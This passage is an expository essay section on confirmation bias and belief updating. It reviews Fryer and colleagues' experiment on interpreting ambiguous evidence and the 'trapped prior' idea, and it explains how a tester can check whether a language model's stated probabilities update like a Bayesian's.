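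People could protect themselves by remembering which evidence was ambiguous, or by interpreting some of it against their current view. In the example, where half the signals are ambiguous, someone who follows their current belief less than two-thirds of the time when interpreting those signals is certain to learn the truth eventually. Until then, however, they will often act on interpretations they think are probably wrong. Fryer and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient person can do almost as well as someone who knew the answer all along. The person only has to interpret ambiguous evidence by tossing a coin for long enough at the start, and then follow their belief from then on.

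To test the model, Fryer and colleagues recruited 608 people online and asked how strongly they believed that human activity causes rising temperatures, and that the death penalty deters murder. Participants read six short summaries of published research on each topic. Other people had already rated two of these as strongly in favour, two as strongly against and two as in between. Participants rated each summary on a 16-point scale, could not go back to it, and then stated their belief again.

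People's interpretations of the summaries followed their prior beliefs. Ratings of a summary differed by 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite extremes of prior belief, and the relationship hardly changed when Fryer and colleagues controlled for education, income and political affiliation. After people read the summaries, their beliefs about climate change became significantly more spread out, but their beliefs about the death penalty did not.

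Fryer and colleagues also stress that over half the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics. But someone who moved at random on both topics, with equal chances of going towards the average or away from it, would do so three times out of four. Nobody assigned the prior beliefs at random, so the link between belief and interpretation is also open to the same objection as the 1979 experiment. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a rich enough set of background beliefs could behave as their participants did. For example, two people who trust different research methods can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same study.

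In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that clients' confirmation bias reinforced their first impressions of an adviser. They read their results as favouring models in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

Scott Alexander's "trapped prior" is a similar but informal idea. It is a belief so strong that it shapes how a person experiences the evidence against it, so the evidence fails to weaken it. The experiments support the claim that belief shapes interpretation, but they give much less support to the claim that contrary evidence then fails to weaken the belief. Six summaries or one film cannot show that a belief would survive unlimited contrary evidence, and in the models this happens only above a threshold that none of these experiments measured. The forecasters are some evidence that trapped priors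 are not the norm, since on average they retreated from confident positions too readily. But an average can hide a stubborn minority, and people who volunteer to update their forecasts for years are probably not the most stubborn.

### Testing a language model

Language models can also state probabilities, so a tester can check their beliefs for the same faults. The martingale property gives a test of how a model learns from its prompt. Suppose the prompt lists some coin tosses, and the model gives the next toss a 60% chance of heads. If the tester adds a head to the list, the model gives the following toss a 70% chance of heads, and if the tester adds a tail, it gives 50%. From the original prompt, the model's probability of heads on the toss after next is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 62%. A Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses doesn't matter must give both tosses the same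 probability of heads, so this model is not reasoning like one.

A model that answered 50% whatever it read would pass this test. To find out whether a model's belief swings, sticks or recovers, a tester has to give it evidence for one side and then matching evidence for the other. In the earlier example of a coin with two possible biases, ten heads and then ten tails should leave the model at 50%, where it started. If it stayed at 90%, it would be giving too much weight to the earlier evidence, and if it fell to 10%, too much to the latest.

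Inconsistent answers can look like changes of mind. Random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points add 0.005 to the measured movement at each step. After fifty steps that comes to 0.25, the total movement expected of an exact Bayesian who starts at even odds. A tester can reduce this error by asking each question many times and averaging the answers.

A tester can't rely on calibration either, which means, for example, that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated and still keep changing its mind forever. The Fangraphs program was also well calibrated but failed their test.
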